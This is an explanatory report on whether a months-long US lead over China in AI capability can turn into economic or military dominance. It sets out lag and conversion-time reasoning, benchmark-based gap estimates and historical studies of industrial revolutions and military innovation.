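# Whether a lead in AI capability turns into economic and military dominance before rivals catch up

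## The question and the two main answers

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Since 2023 the most capable models have come from American companies, with Chinese companies some months behind, and officials in both countries treat the gap as a matter of national power. But a model adds to a country's power only when it changes what the country's firms produce, what its laboratories discover or what its armed forces can do, and the advantage over a rival lasts only until the rival makes the same change. The value of a lead therefore depends on both how fast the leader can put AI to use and how fast its rival catches up.

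### From a better model to national power

The broadest route from an AI lead to dominance is economic output. If AI does part of the work of accountants, programmers and factory planners, the same population produces more, and a larger economy can pay for larger armed forces. But firms first have to buy the systems, reorganize jobs around them and often build new facilities. A second route is research. A model that speeds up science leads to better materials, drugs and chips sooner. It also leads to better AI sooner, which can speed up research further, and much of the argument below depends on this feedback loop.

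AI can also feed directly into weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements, lists those that writers on the subject expect: new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and large coordinated drone swarms. A cyberattack requires a model, some computers and a target, whereas a drone swarm requires factories and a missile shield requires a great many of them. Finally, AI can change how an army works without any new weapon, by sorting intelligence faster and shortening the time between spotting something and deciding how to respond. Procurement, training and the habits of commanders delay these changes.

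Dominance requires much more than an advantage, which can be any edge, such as a year of faster growth or a better drone. A country is economically dominant if rivals have to accept its terms because they can't make what it makes or buy it elsewhere. It is militarily dominant if it could defeat or disarm a rival with losses it would accept, whatever the rival did in response. Neither kind of dominance automatically brings the other. In 1900 the United States had the world's largest economy but a small army, and the Soviet Union later held it to a nuclear stalemate with a much smaller economy. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to distinguish the two, because a country with half its rival's output can still destroy the rival's cities if a few dozen of its missiles would survive a first strike.

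People who expect the most from AI talk about a "decisive strategic advantage". Amadori and colleagues explain that the term means superiority great enough for one actor to dominate the rest of the world both economically and militarily.

### Lags, conversion and the window

Much of the disagreement comes from using "lead" for several different quantities. The *capability lead* is how much more one country's best AI systems can do than another's. Capability has no natural unit, so analysts usually express the lead as time. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader's AI was as capable as the follower's is now, and analysts can estimate it from test scores alone. The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing. It depends on future conditions that test scores don't measure, such as how many chips the follower can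 get.

Calendar lag and catch-up time can differ greatly. Suppose a Chinese laboratory matches the best American model, and the next day an American company releases a far better one. The calendar lag is then one day, but the Chinese laboratory may need half a year to catch up.

*Conversion time* is the time from having an AI capability to having the output or military strength that it makes possible. The *window of advantage* is the period in which the leader has put a capability to use at scale and the follower has not. Say the leader reaches some capability in month 0 and the follower reaches it L months later. The leader needs C1 months to convert it and the follower needs C2. The leader is ready in month C1, the follower in month L + C2, and so the window lasts

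L + C2 − C1 months.

If the result is negative, the follower is ready first and has the window instead. The table uses L = 7, which is close to current estimates for the United States and China, but the conversion times are illustrative.

| C1 (leader) | C2 (follower) | Leader ready | Follower ready | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | month 60 | month 67 | 7 months, for the leader |
| 60 | 48 | month 60 | month 55 | 5 months, for the follower |
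| 6 | 6 | month 6 | month 13 | 7 months, for the leader |

If conversion is equally slow on both sides, the leader's window stays the same length but starts later. With 60 months each, the leader still has a seven-month window, starting five years later. A difference in conversion speed matters far more, because a follower that converts 12 months faster than the leader finishes five months ahead, even though it never had the better model.

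A stricter test is whether the leader converts its lead before the rival has the capability, which requires C1 to be less than L. A leader that needs six months to convert passes this test, but one that needs 60 months fails it, even though the window is seven months long in both cases. When conversion takes 60 months, the follower has the same AI for the last 53 of them, so it can see what is coming and start building or making threats. When conversion takes six months, the leader is ready to act against a rival that has nothing comparable.

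The formula is crude because conversion has no single finishing date. Software firms change before steelworks, and cyber units before navies. The formula also gives only the length of the window, and what a leader can do in seven months depends on how fast everything is changing. If one of two otherwise identical economies is seven months ahead, it is less than 2 percent larger when both grow at 3 percent a year, but about 50 percent larger when both double every year.

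### Spreading the technology, or getting there first

One answer is that power goes to whoever spreads AI best. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre argue that the American government is fixated on being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. They say China's best models are only months behind, and that as such models become easier to get, being first may matter much less than using them effectively. They count at least five contests where Washington tends to see one: to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into the economy, to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety that both sides should want to avoid. They think the United States is narrowly ahead on innovation and in a more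 precarious position on the other four.

In the formula's terms, L is small and may get smaller, so the difference between C2 and C1 settles the outcome. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, defends the first half of this claim by arguing that AI is software, which leaks and gets copied too quickly for anyone to keep it to themselves. The best-known case for the second half comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on past industrial revolutions. The position's weak point is its assumption that people and institutions will still have to absorb AI at their own pace. If AI could do this work itself, by redesigning the factory or running the procurement office, past conversion times would be a poor guide.

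The opposing answer is that a lead of months could be enough. The standard statement of this view is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori et al.), because a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. In his account, superhuman AI would break into the rival's computers, design new weapons, and direct an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots and production accelerates. He thought the resulting advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents, partly because robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

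People who cite the claim tend to forget that he stated it as a conditional and called it plausible. It also doesn't separate a growing lead in capability from a growing lead in time. Amadori and colleagues report a belief, common in this camp, that once AI does the research any gap can only grow. If both countries follow the same steepening curve seven months apart, the capability lead grows without limit, but the follower stays seven months behind. Aschenbrenner's claim requires only that the capability lead grow. For the follower to fall further behind in time as well, the leader's AI must help the leader alone, which would no longer be true if the follower stole or copied the model.

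Aschenbrenner expected armed forces without superhuman AI to be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". On the natural reading, the months describe the lead in AI and the years describe the time needed to turn that lead into military force. On that timetable, a seven-month lag would fail the strict test, because rivals would catch up first. His conclusion still holds if the lag lengthens in the meantime, or if production is by then growing so fast that a seven-month lead is worth a great deal. Either is possible, but both need an argument beyond the observation that one side has the better model.

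Both answers assume that the leader controls its AI. Amadori and colleagues treat the view that control will fail as a separate doctrine, under which the lead is worth nothing to the country that holds it. They also describe a "replacement" doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce weapons that let one country prevail over all others. This doctrine is compatible with the first answer but differs from it, because someone could expect AI to overturn the military balance and still think the benefit will go to the country that fields it widely.

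### How far behind China is

Published estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to nine months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it measures the lag as the time since the leading American model last scored no higher than the current best Chinese model, treating scores less than a point apart as equal. In data through December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

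For 2026, Epoch AI has published a related figure, the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This is a reasonable proxy because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. As of May, the gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. Those numbers do not quite match, since Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes 8 points about seven months of progress. The one-day lag described above probably explains the difference. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes large performance gains in two American models announced in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a gap that has just opened can be large in points even though little time has passed.

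The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released in April 2026, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a gap of six months. The most recent figures, from an Epoch comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, put the gap at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited them in late November.

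Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reached a very different result. It found that the performance gap had effectively closed, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. Much of the difference probably comes from the unit of measurement. Abiri cites the index's 2025 edition for a gap that fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, but those figures are differences between test scores, which shrink whenever a test is easy enough for both sides to approach full marks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test. The right-hand column gives the best score among three American models that CAISI also tested.

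| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Best US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Advanced high-school mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 |

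The two countries would be nearly level on an index of mathematics and science questions, but China would be far behind on one made of PortBench and ExploitBench. Published rankings differ in the same way. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of a 3 percent gap, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 and 83.4. Seven weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which had changed its method in the meantime, against 65 for the best American model, a gap of 28 percent. Because the two estimates come from different measures, the larger gap doesn't show that Chinese AI collapsed in those seven weeks.

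Developers can also train towards a test if it is public. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's own paper, which CFR quotes, put V4 three to six months behind, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, so its findings call for some caution. Still, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

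Estimates of a lead depend on when it is measured and on which tasks, as Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows. When it appeared in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the top American models at one kind of web programming. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. By September it had fallen from third place to ninth in one general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The cyber result may matter most for power. A software attack needs little conversion, so a lead of months has its best chance of passing the strict test here,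 although the simulated network had no defenders.

The size of the lead also depends on whether unreleased models count. The forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap between the two countries at less than two months if only public releases are compared, and at about six months if Mythos is counted from February, when Anthropic already had it in-house.

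On this evidence, six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the gap for late 2026, and Dan Wang, a writer on China at the Hoover Institution, gives the same range in The Freedom Frequency. The catch-up time could well be longer. Wang puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has helped Chinese laboratories keep up, but American companies are getting better at blocking it. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could reach nine months as a result.

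Nobody has a figure for how large a lead would be large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Qian attributes this to people confusing the lead in models with China's other possible strengths, from electricity and engineers to the use of AI across the economy. These affect different terms of the sum. Electricity and engineers affect how long China will take to catch up, though Qian doubts that they help much while advanced chips are scarce. Wide use of AI affects C2, and it could be worth more than the whole of L.

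Since L is known to within a few months, the dispute is mostly about conversion times and how much a short window is worth. Past industrial revolutions and military innovations provide conversion times for earlier technologies and some evidence on whether inventors or adopters benefited more. Figures on AI adoption in the two countries bear directly on the difference between C2 and C1 only if use turns into output or fighting strength. Studies of firms and the experience of armed forces can check whether it does. Growth models can establish when a fixed lag produces a large economic gap. The boldest estimates of C1 come from engineering calculations of how quickly robots could build more robots. Because a rival may act before any window opens, some researchers have modelled near-parity, in which neither side's AI is more than months ahead. One of these models is built around catch-up time.

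## Historical studies of industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding has made the fullest historical case that conversion time matters more than a capability lead. He set it out in 2024 in an article, *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, and a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that in each industrial revolution, the country that spread a general-purpose technology through its whole economy came out ahead, even when foreigners had invented much of it.

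### Leading sectors and diffusion

Ding argues against the theory of leading sectors, which George Modelski and William Thompson developed at length in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). In this theory, a breakthrough creates a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton spinning or synthetic dyes. The country whose firms enter it first earns monopoly profits, which pay for further growth and for armed forces, until other countries learn to make the same goods. A government that believes this will spend heavily on research and try to stop its best inventions from leaking abroad.

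Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews in *Asia Policy* with a reply by Ding, gives his definition of them as technologies with room for continual improvement, uses across the economy and synergies with other advances. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that one country can hardly monopolize all the innovations in something as basic as electricity. The gains therefore go to whichever country uses it in the most kinds of production, and they come late because each industry first has to change how it works.

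| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology changes the ranking of powers | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| What gives a country its advantage | Inventing first and keeping a monopoly | Adopting widely |
| Where productivity rises | In a few new industries | In most industries |
| Whose skills matter most | Leading scientists and inventors | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

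The leading-sector and general-purpose-technology theories often concern the same inventions but differ over where and when to expect the effects. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), the Oxford thesis that preceded the book, lists iron and steam as candidates for both categories in the first industrial revolution. If steam mattered as a leading sector, the gains should appear early and among engine makers, rather than decades later in the mills, mines and railways that used the engines, as they should if it mattered as a general-purpose technology.

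Ordinary engineers matter so much in the theory because someone has to adapt the technology to each workplace. A brewery, for example, needs steam power arranged differently from a shipyard. Ding calls the schools, courses and technical associations that train these engineers "skill infrastructure". He told China Leadership Monitor that these institutions relieve the shortage of engineers and carry information between the firms that make a technology and the firms that use it.

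The institutions that spread engineering knowledge have looked different in each industrial revolution, from night lectures at the mechanics' institutes of industrial Britain to modern computer science degrees. In his reply to Wei and Solingen, two of the *Asia Policy* reviewers, Ding concedes that he does not specify which arrangements work. He says only that they have all served to broaden and systematize the engineering knowledge that a technology needs. This weakens his theory, because historians who can recognize good institutions only by their results are likely to find them wherever a technology spread.

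In *Research*, a web page of his abstracts, Ding says he tested the two theories against each other in three cases: Britain's rise in the early 19th century, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to America in the late 20th century. In each case he looked at when productivity rose, whether the winner led in invention or in adoption, and how many industries shared the gains. He also considered whether foreign threats had pushed states to adopt technology, and whether different varieties of capitalism suited different technologies.

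His claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was asking how technology made Britain the economic leader, if technology drove its rise, and was not offering an overall explanation of that rise. So even if the evidence clearly favored diffusion over leading sectors, it would not prove that technology, rather than population, natural resources or war, decided who rose.

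### The three cases

British cotton output surged after the invention in the 1760s of two spinning machines, the spinning jenny and the water frame, and Britain came to dominate world trade in cotton goods. But textiles contributed only a small part of the later gains in productivity, industrial production and income per head, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book for the IMF's magazine. This counts against the leading-sector theory in what should be its best example, since the theory predicts that the whole economy would accelerate soon after the inventions and that cotton would account for much of the growth. Ding credits the spread of machinery and the factory system across many industries, which took until the early 19th century to have its full effect. According to Drezner's summary of the institutional side of the case, British associations supported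 a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

Ding's argument needs growth that was both slow and broad, and the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for broad growth. In the 1980s and 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley did most to establish the slow start by sharply lowering estimates of British growth before 1830. But they also thought that only a few industries, including cotton and iron, had fast productivity growth. Peter Temin disagreed in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), using trade records to argue that many other industries had advanced too.

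By 1914 the United States had overtaken Britain in productivity. Germany, which a leading-sector theorist might have expected to come out ahead, had the world's leading chemists and dye makers but did not turn that lead into the highest productivity across its economy, and American firms were not first in most of the new industries. Leading-sector theory would have gained support if either had happened. Ding found that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted on Princeton University Press's page for the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Even in chemicals, Wei and Solingen note, Ding finds that the United States gained more by using basic chemical processes in many industries than Germany did from its star scientists.

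Ding attributes the American lead to the widespread use of interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used machine tools, which cut and shape metal, to make parts so uniform that any one would fit any machine of the same model. These methods spread from one metalworking trade to another, and the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers to apply them.

Stephen Broadberry's *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998) poses a problem for this explanation. Broadberry compared productivity industry by industry and found that both countries gained on Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and by improving services. American manufacturing had already been far more productive than British manufacturing for decades, and the gap widened little. His results also count against the leading-sector theory, since steel and chemicals are part of manufacturing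 too. But they suggest that machine tools better explain why American factories were ahead than when the American economy as a whole took the lead.

The Japanese case is the most informative because the two theories predict different winners. Wellisz recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economic power. Japanese productivity instead stalled in the following decade. If it had passed America's, that would have been strong evidence against Ding's theory. Ding's best evidence is a comparison of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. He told China Leadership Monitor that Japan's productivity growth kept pace with America's in the industries that made computers and communications equipment, but fell far behind in the industries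 that used these products intensively.

Bad banking could have produced the same pattern. Japan's property and stock bubble burst at the start of the 1990s, and its banks kept lending to insolvent borrowers for years. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap's *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008) found this most common in industries sheltered from foreign competition, such as construction, retailing and services. Few of these industries make computers, and some should benefit considerably from using them. Europe offers some support for Ding. Western Europe had no banking collapse on Japan's scale, but van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer's *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008) found that it also fell behind the United States after the mid-1990s, mostly in services such as retailing and finance.

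Kang, another of the *Asia Policy* reviewers, doubts that Japan was ever a real contender. It had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed much higher output per head to match the American total. He also blames its slow growth after 1990 on complacency and a lack of economic reform. Ding replies that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, and that Japan came close on both in the early 1990s, when its output per head peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent.

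Those two figures can't come from the same measure. Japan had about half of America's population, by Ding's estimate, so 85 percent of America's output per head would give it only about 43 percent of America's total output. The higher figure presumably reflects the strong yen of the time. Ding's answer shows that Japan was a great power, but not that better use of computers could have made it the largest economy. Kang points out that China, with four times America's population, could equal its total output with a quarter of its output per head. Ding objects that a large population also absorbs resources in welfare and domestic security, so equal output would not mean equal power. Still, his theory is about who leads in productivity, which doesn't settle who dominates, because a less productive country can have a bigger economy and a bigger army.

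Ding's book also tests part of the theory statistically on a much wider group of countries, and reports that those with a broader base of software-engineering skills adopted computers faster. Wei and Solingen see this as a check on whether the theory holds beyond the great powers. But the test covers only the link from skills to adoption. Most of these countries were never candidates for economic leadership, so the evidence linking adoption to leadership still comes from the three cases.

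### Why electric factories took forty years

Ding's theory needs an explanation of why the benefits of general-purpose technologies arrive so late. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic one in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At the time, economists could not find the benefits of computers in the productivity figures, and David pointed out that electricity had once presented the same puzzle. The first central power stations opened in New York and London in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came over the next decade.

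A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine, so machines had to stand within reach of the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. Owners built several floors so that the shafts on each could share the engine, and the walls and ceilings had to be strong enough to carry the machinery. The whole system turned even if only a few machines were in use, and repairing one part could stop all the others.

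At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place, which saved some fuel but changed little else. Others gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The big savings came when every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order of the work and cranes moving materials overhead. Managers could shut down or rearrange one section while the rest kept running.

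Engineers understood many of these advantages well before most factories had them. David's main explanation for the delay is that the old plants still worked. An owner with a sound steam-powered mill would lose money by scrapping it, and electricity was expensive until large utilities brought the price down in the 1910s and 1920s. The new design spread fastest in industries that were growing and had to build plants anyway, such as tobacco, metal products, vehicles and electrical machinery. Firms also had to find architects and engineers who knew how to plan an electric factory. Manufacturing productivity in the United States grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David estimated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of that increase, though this doesn't prove that the motors caused it.

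When factories take decades to convert to a new technology, the year in which each of two rival countries gets it matters little. If one country takes 40 years to convert, a rival that gets dynamos two years later but converts in 30 years finishes eight years ahead. Fast-growing economies have an advantage because more of their factories are new. Electricity came too late to explain why the United States passed Britain before 1914, which is one reason Ding's account of that case relies on machine tools and interchangeable parts.

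David's comparison with computers held up well. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, a few years after he wrote, and many economists attributed much of the increase to information technology. Growth slowed again about a decade later.

### How soon technologies arrive, and how much countries use them

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. Comin and Hobijn estimated each technology's adoption lag, the time between its invention and its arrival in a country. They inferred it from the shape of the growth in use, because records of the first user are rare and one early user is little evidence of wider use. The average lag was 45 years, but newer technologies arrived much sooner. The average was over a century for steam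 and motor ships and under 20 years for personal computers. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

One country might get the telephone in the same decade as another and still have a tenth as many telephones per person 50 years later. In *Technology Usage Lags* (2008), Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito measured this difference by applying the calendar lag to use instead of invention. They counted how many years earlier the United States had used a technology as intensively as another country did at the time of comparison. The lags were often as long as the corresponding lags in income per head, and a country that was far behind in one technology tended to be far behind in others. A general diffusion capacity, as Ding proposes, would produce this pattern, but so would rich countries' ability to afford more of everything.

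Comin and Martí Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. The paper attributes much of the divergence in incomes during the 19th century to technologies arriving late in poor countries, and the divergence during the 20th to less intensive use.

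The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI in the United States or China, because it includes many poor countries and old technologies, and both countries already have AI. The finding about use is more relevant. A gap of six to nine months between the best models is a difference in when the technology arrives, and during the 20th century such differences became less and less useful for predicting which countries gained. Most of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to two large industrial economies, though, because the widest gaps in the data are between rich and poor countries.

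### Hindsight, invention and politics

Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in retrospect. Historians call steam and electricity general-purpose technologies because both came into wide use, and they would not apply the term to a promising technology that never spread. The claim that countries gain from technologies that spread widely is then nearly true by definition. Ding replies that researchers can now identify general-purpose technologies early. One method searches patents for a technology's vocabulary and counts how many fields use it.

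He also offers China Leadership Monitor a simple test that compares AI with electric vehicles. Advances in AI are changing the electric vehicle industry, for instance by predicting when parts need maintenance, but advances in electric vehicles are not changing AI. He concludes that China's strength in electric vehicles will not transform its economy, whereas wide use of AI could. This is good evidence that AI has broad uses, but it reveals little about how large the gains will be or how soon they will come.

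Invention and diffusion also reinforce each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. A factory that uses machine tools finds their faults, and its suppliers build better ones. A country that invents a technology has the first engineers who understand it and the first customers to try it. The United States of the 1990s was the leading user of computers and also the home of Intel and Microsoft, so a defender of the leading-sector theory could say that America won by recapturing the most valuable parts of the industry. Ding's comparison of industries partly answers this. If making the technology had been decisive, Japan should have fallen behind most clearly among the firms that made it, but the big difference was among the firms that used it. Wei and Solingen also think the Japanese case helps to separate invention from diffusion, because it shows early dominance without wide adoption.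 But it is a single case, and Ding has no example of the opposite, a country that led for long in use while remaining weak in invention.

Drezner also finds the theory "devoid of politics". Wide adoption creates losers, who can block it, and if the payoff takes decades, few politicians will see the benefit. Ding agrees that the beneficiaries of diffusion are numerous, scattered and hard to organize, while policies for a favoured industry benefit a smaller and more united group. He suggests that decentralized systems may do better because they respond faster to changing demand for skills. He contrasts them with the Soviet Union, which pioneered innovations but lacked the market institutions to spread them.

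Wei and Solingen add that countries may depend on foreign suppliers or standards to adopt a technology, and that a rival can cut these off. Ding's cases provide little evidence about this problem, which American limits on chip sales to China have made pressing. Ding opposes the limits as a product of leading-sector thinking because they are meant to monopolize innovation. But a country needs chips to run AI as well as to invent it, so a shortage could also slow adoption. Export controls would then lengthen China's conversion time, which is important in Ding's theory.

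### When the technology can do the engineers' work

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding does not address this question in his reply to the reviewers, though it may be the most important one for anyone applying his theory to AI. A sufficiently capable AI system might redesign a factory around itself and train new engineers, neither of which an electric motor could do.

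Electrification gives some idea of how much time this could save. AI could plausibly shorten the search for a good factory layout and relieve the shortage of people who knew how to plan one. It would do much less to speed up the replacement of steam-powered mills that still worked well, or the construction of power stations. David thought the old plants were the main cause of the delay. If he was right, unlimited free engineering advice in 1890 would have brought the electric factory forward, but probably not by most of the 40 years. Advice that made new plants enormously more profitable could have saved more time, because owners would then have scrapped working equipment.

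Much of the work AI can do today takes place on computers, so adopting it there doesn't require removing shafts or replacing buildings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations will still change at a human pace. The historical record can't settle whether they are right, because every technology in it depended on people to adapt it.

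If AI does supply the skills, Ding's theory loses much of what distinguishes it from the leading-sector theory. In his account, the countries that had trained the most ordinary engineers won, and he uses the same reasoning to judge the United States well placed to win the race to spread AI. If a company can instead hire AI by the hour to do engineering work, the supply of that work depends on how good the country's models are and how many chips it has to run them. A leading-sector theorist would tell a government to seize those same assets, and a country ahead in both would also be ahead in diffusion capacity. A follower that could copy or rent the same models would get some of the same help, although it would still need the chips.

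No past case tests the claim that a lead of months could be decisive. The leading economies of the three industrial revolutions grew by a few percent a year at most, so a seven-month lead would have made too little difference for historians to detect. Ding's cases are good evidence that inventing a technology first was not enough for dominance in economies that grew at those rates and relied on people to spread the technology. His work with Allan Dafoe applies the same argument to armed forces, where a smaller advantage might matter more.

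## Historical studies of military innovation

Electricity took about as long to change armed forces as it did to change factories. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traces the military uses of electricity from the 1870s, when practical dynamos appeared, to the Second World War. The paper examines what happens when a new technology is useful almost everywhere, whereas most research on military innovation concerns single weapons, such as the aircraft carrier or the atomic bomb.

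### How electricity changed armies and navies

Part of electricity's military effect came from many separate uses, few of which looked decisive. Searchlights protected harbors from night attack. Electric circuits let one officer fire all of a battleship's big guns together, and by 1914 about half the British battle fleet had such a system. The telegraph, and later radio, let commanders direct forces they couldn't see. Observers at the time expected something more spectacular, such as electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". That year Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, and by 1918 British interception of German signals had done much to defeat the U-boats.

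Electricity also strengthened armed forces indirectly, through the factories that supplied them. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with such increases, although Britain would have built far more aircraft in wartime even without it.

Radio's military effects came late. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had radio sets in 1900, and the Royal Navy had a patchy global network by 1914. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

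Estimates of the lag between a technology's invention and its military effects depend heavily on which events mark the start and end. Ding and Dafoe's timeline for electrically fired guns begins with a motor invented in 1886, although the British navy had introduced electric firing in the early 1870s. For armies, it ends with the miniguns of the Vietnam War, an odd choice for the completion of electrification. Ding and Dafoe add electricity's 40-year lag to the AI breakthroughs of the early 2010s to suggest that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Given these problems with the dates, this is a rough analogy, and they concede that adoption may be getting faster.

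Ding and Dafoe also ask which countries gain. They argue that an armed force can't electrify just by buying equipment, because it needs a civilian industry that can supply engineers, parts and repairs. They are responding to Drezner, who had argued that technologies developed by private firms spread quickly to weaker countries, and to the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had raised the same possibility for AI. Their example is Russia, which lacked such an industry before 1914. Its military sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russian firms imported essential components and could not replace them when the war cut off supplies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Russian commanders lacked the equipment and training to encipher their radio messages, so the Germans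 could read their marching orders, and took 100,000 prisoners.

To check whether Russia was behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which require a narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. This supports their argument, but a poor country can concentrate its few good engineers on one weapon, so general poverty could still explain the failure with electricity. The submarines also relied on German engines, which became unavailable when the war began.

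### Money and organization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that a state needs both money and the ability to reorganize its military before it can adopt some innovations. Money matters most when each unit is expensive and civilian industry doesn't already make the parts. The organizational demands also vary, since some innovations fit into existing units, while others require a military to recruit different people, train them differently and promote them for different skills. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory, and its predictions depend on the combination of financial and organizational demands.

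| | Little organizational change | Much organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads fast, and the inventor's lead is short | Flexible newcomers adopt first, and established powers may lose ground |
| Expensive | Rich states adopt first, and the lead lasts until another rich state pays | Few states adopt, and those that succeed keep a long lead |

A state that can't adopt an innovation can instead counter it, join an alliance or move towards neutrality, according to Horowitz's dissertation, on which the book builds. Before 1914, for example, France could not build as many of the new battleships as Britain and Germany. It moved its main fleet to the Mediterranean and came to rely on Britain to guard the Channel.

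The new battleships that Britain introduced were each enormously expensive, but a navy that already had older ones could crew and command them without rebuilding its organization from scratch. Rich rivals therefore followed Britain within a few years, while poorer ones bought a few ships or none.

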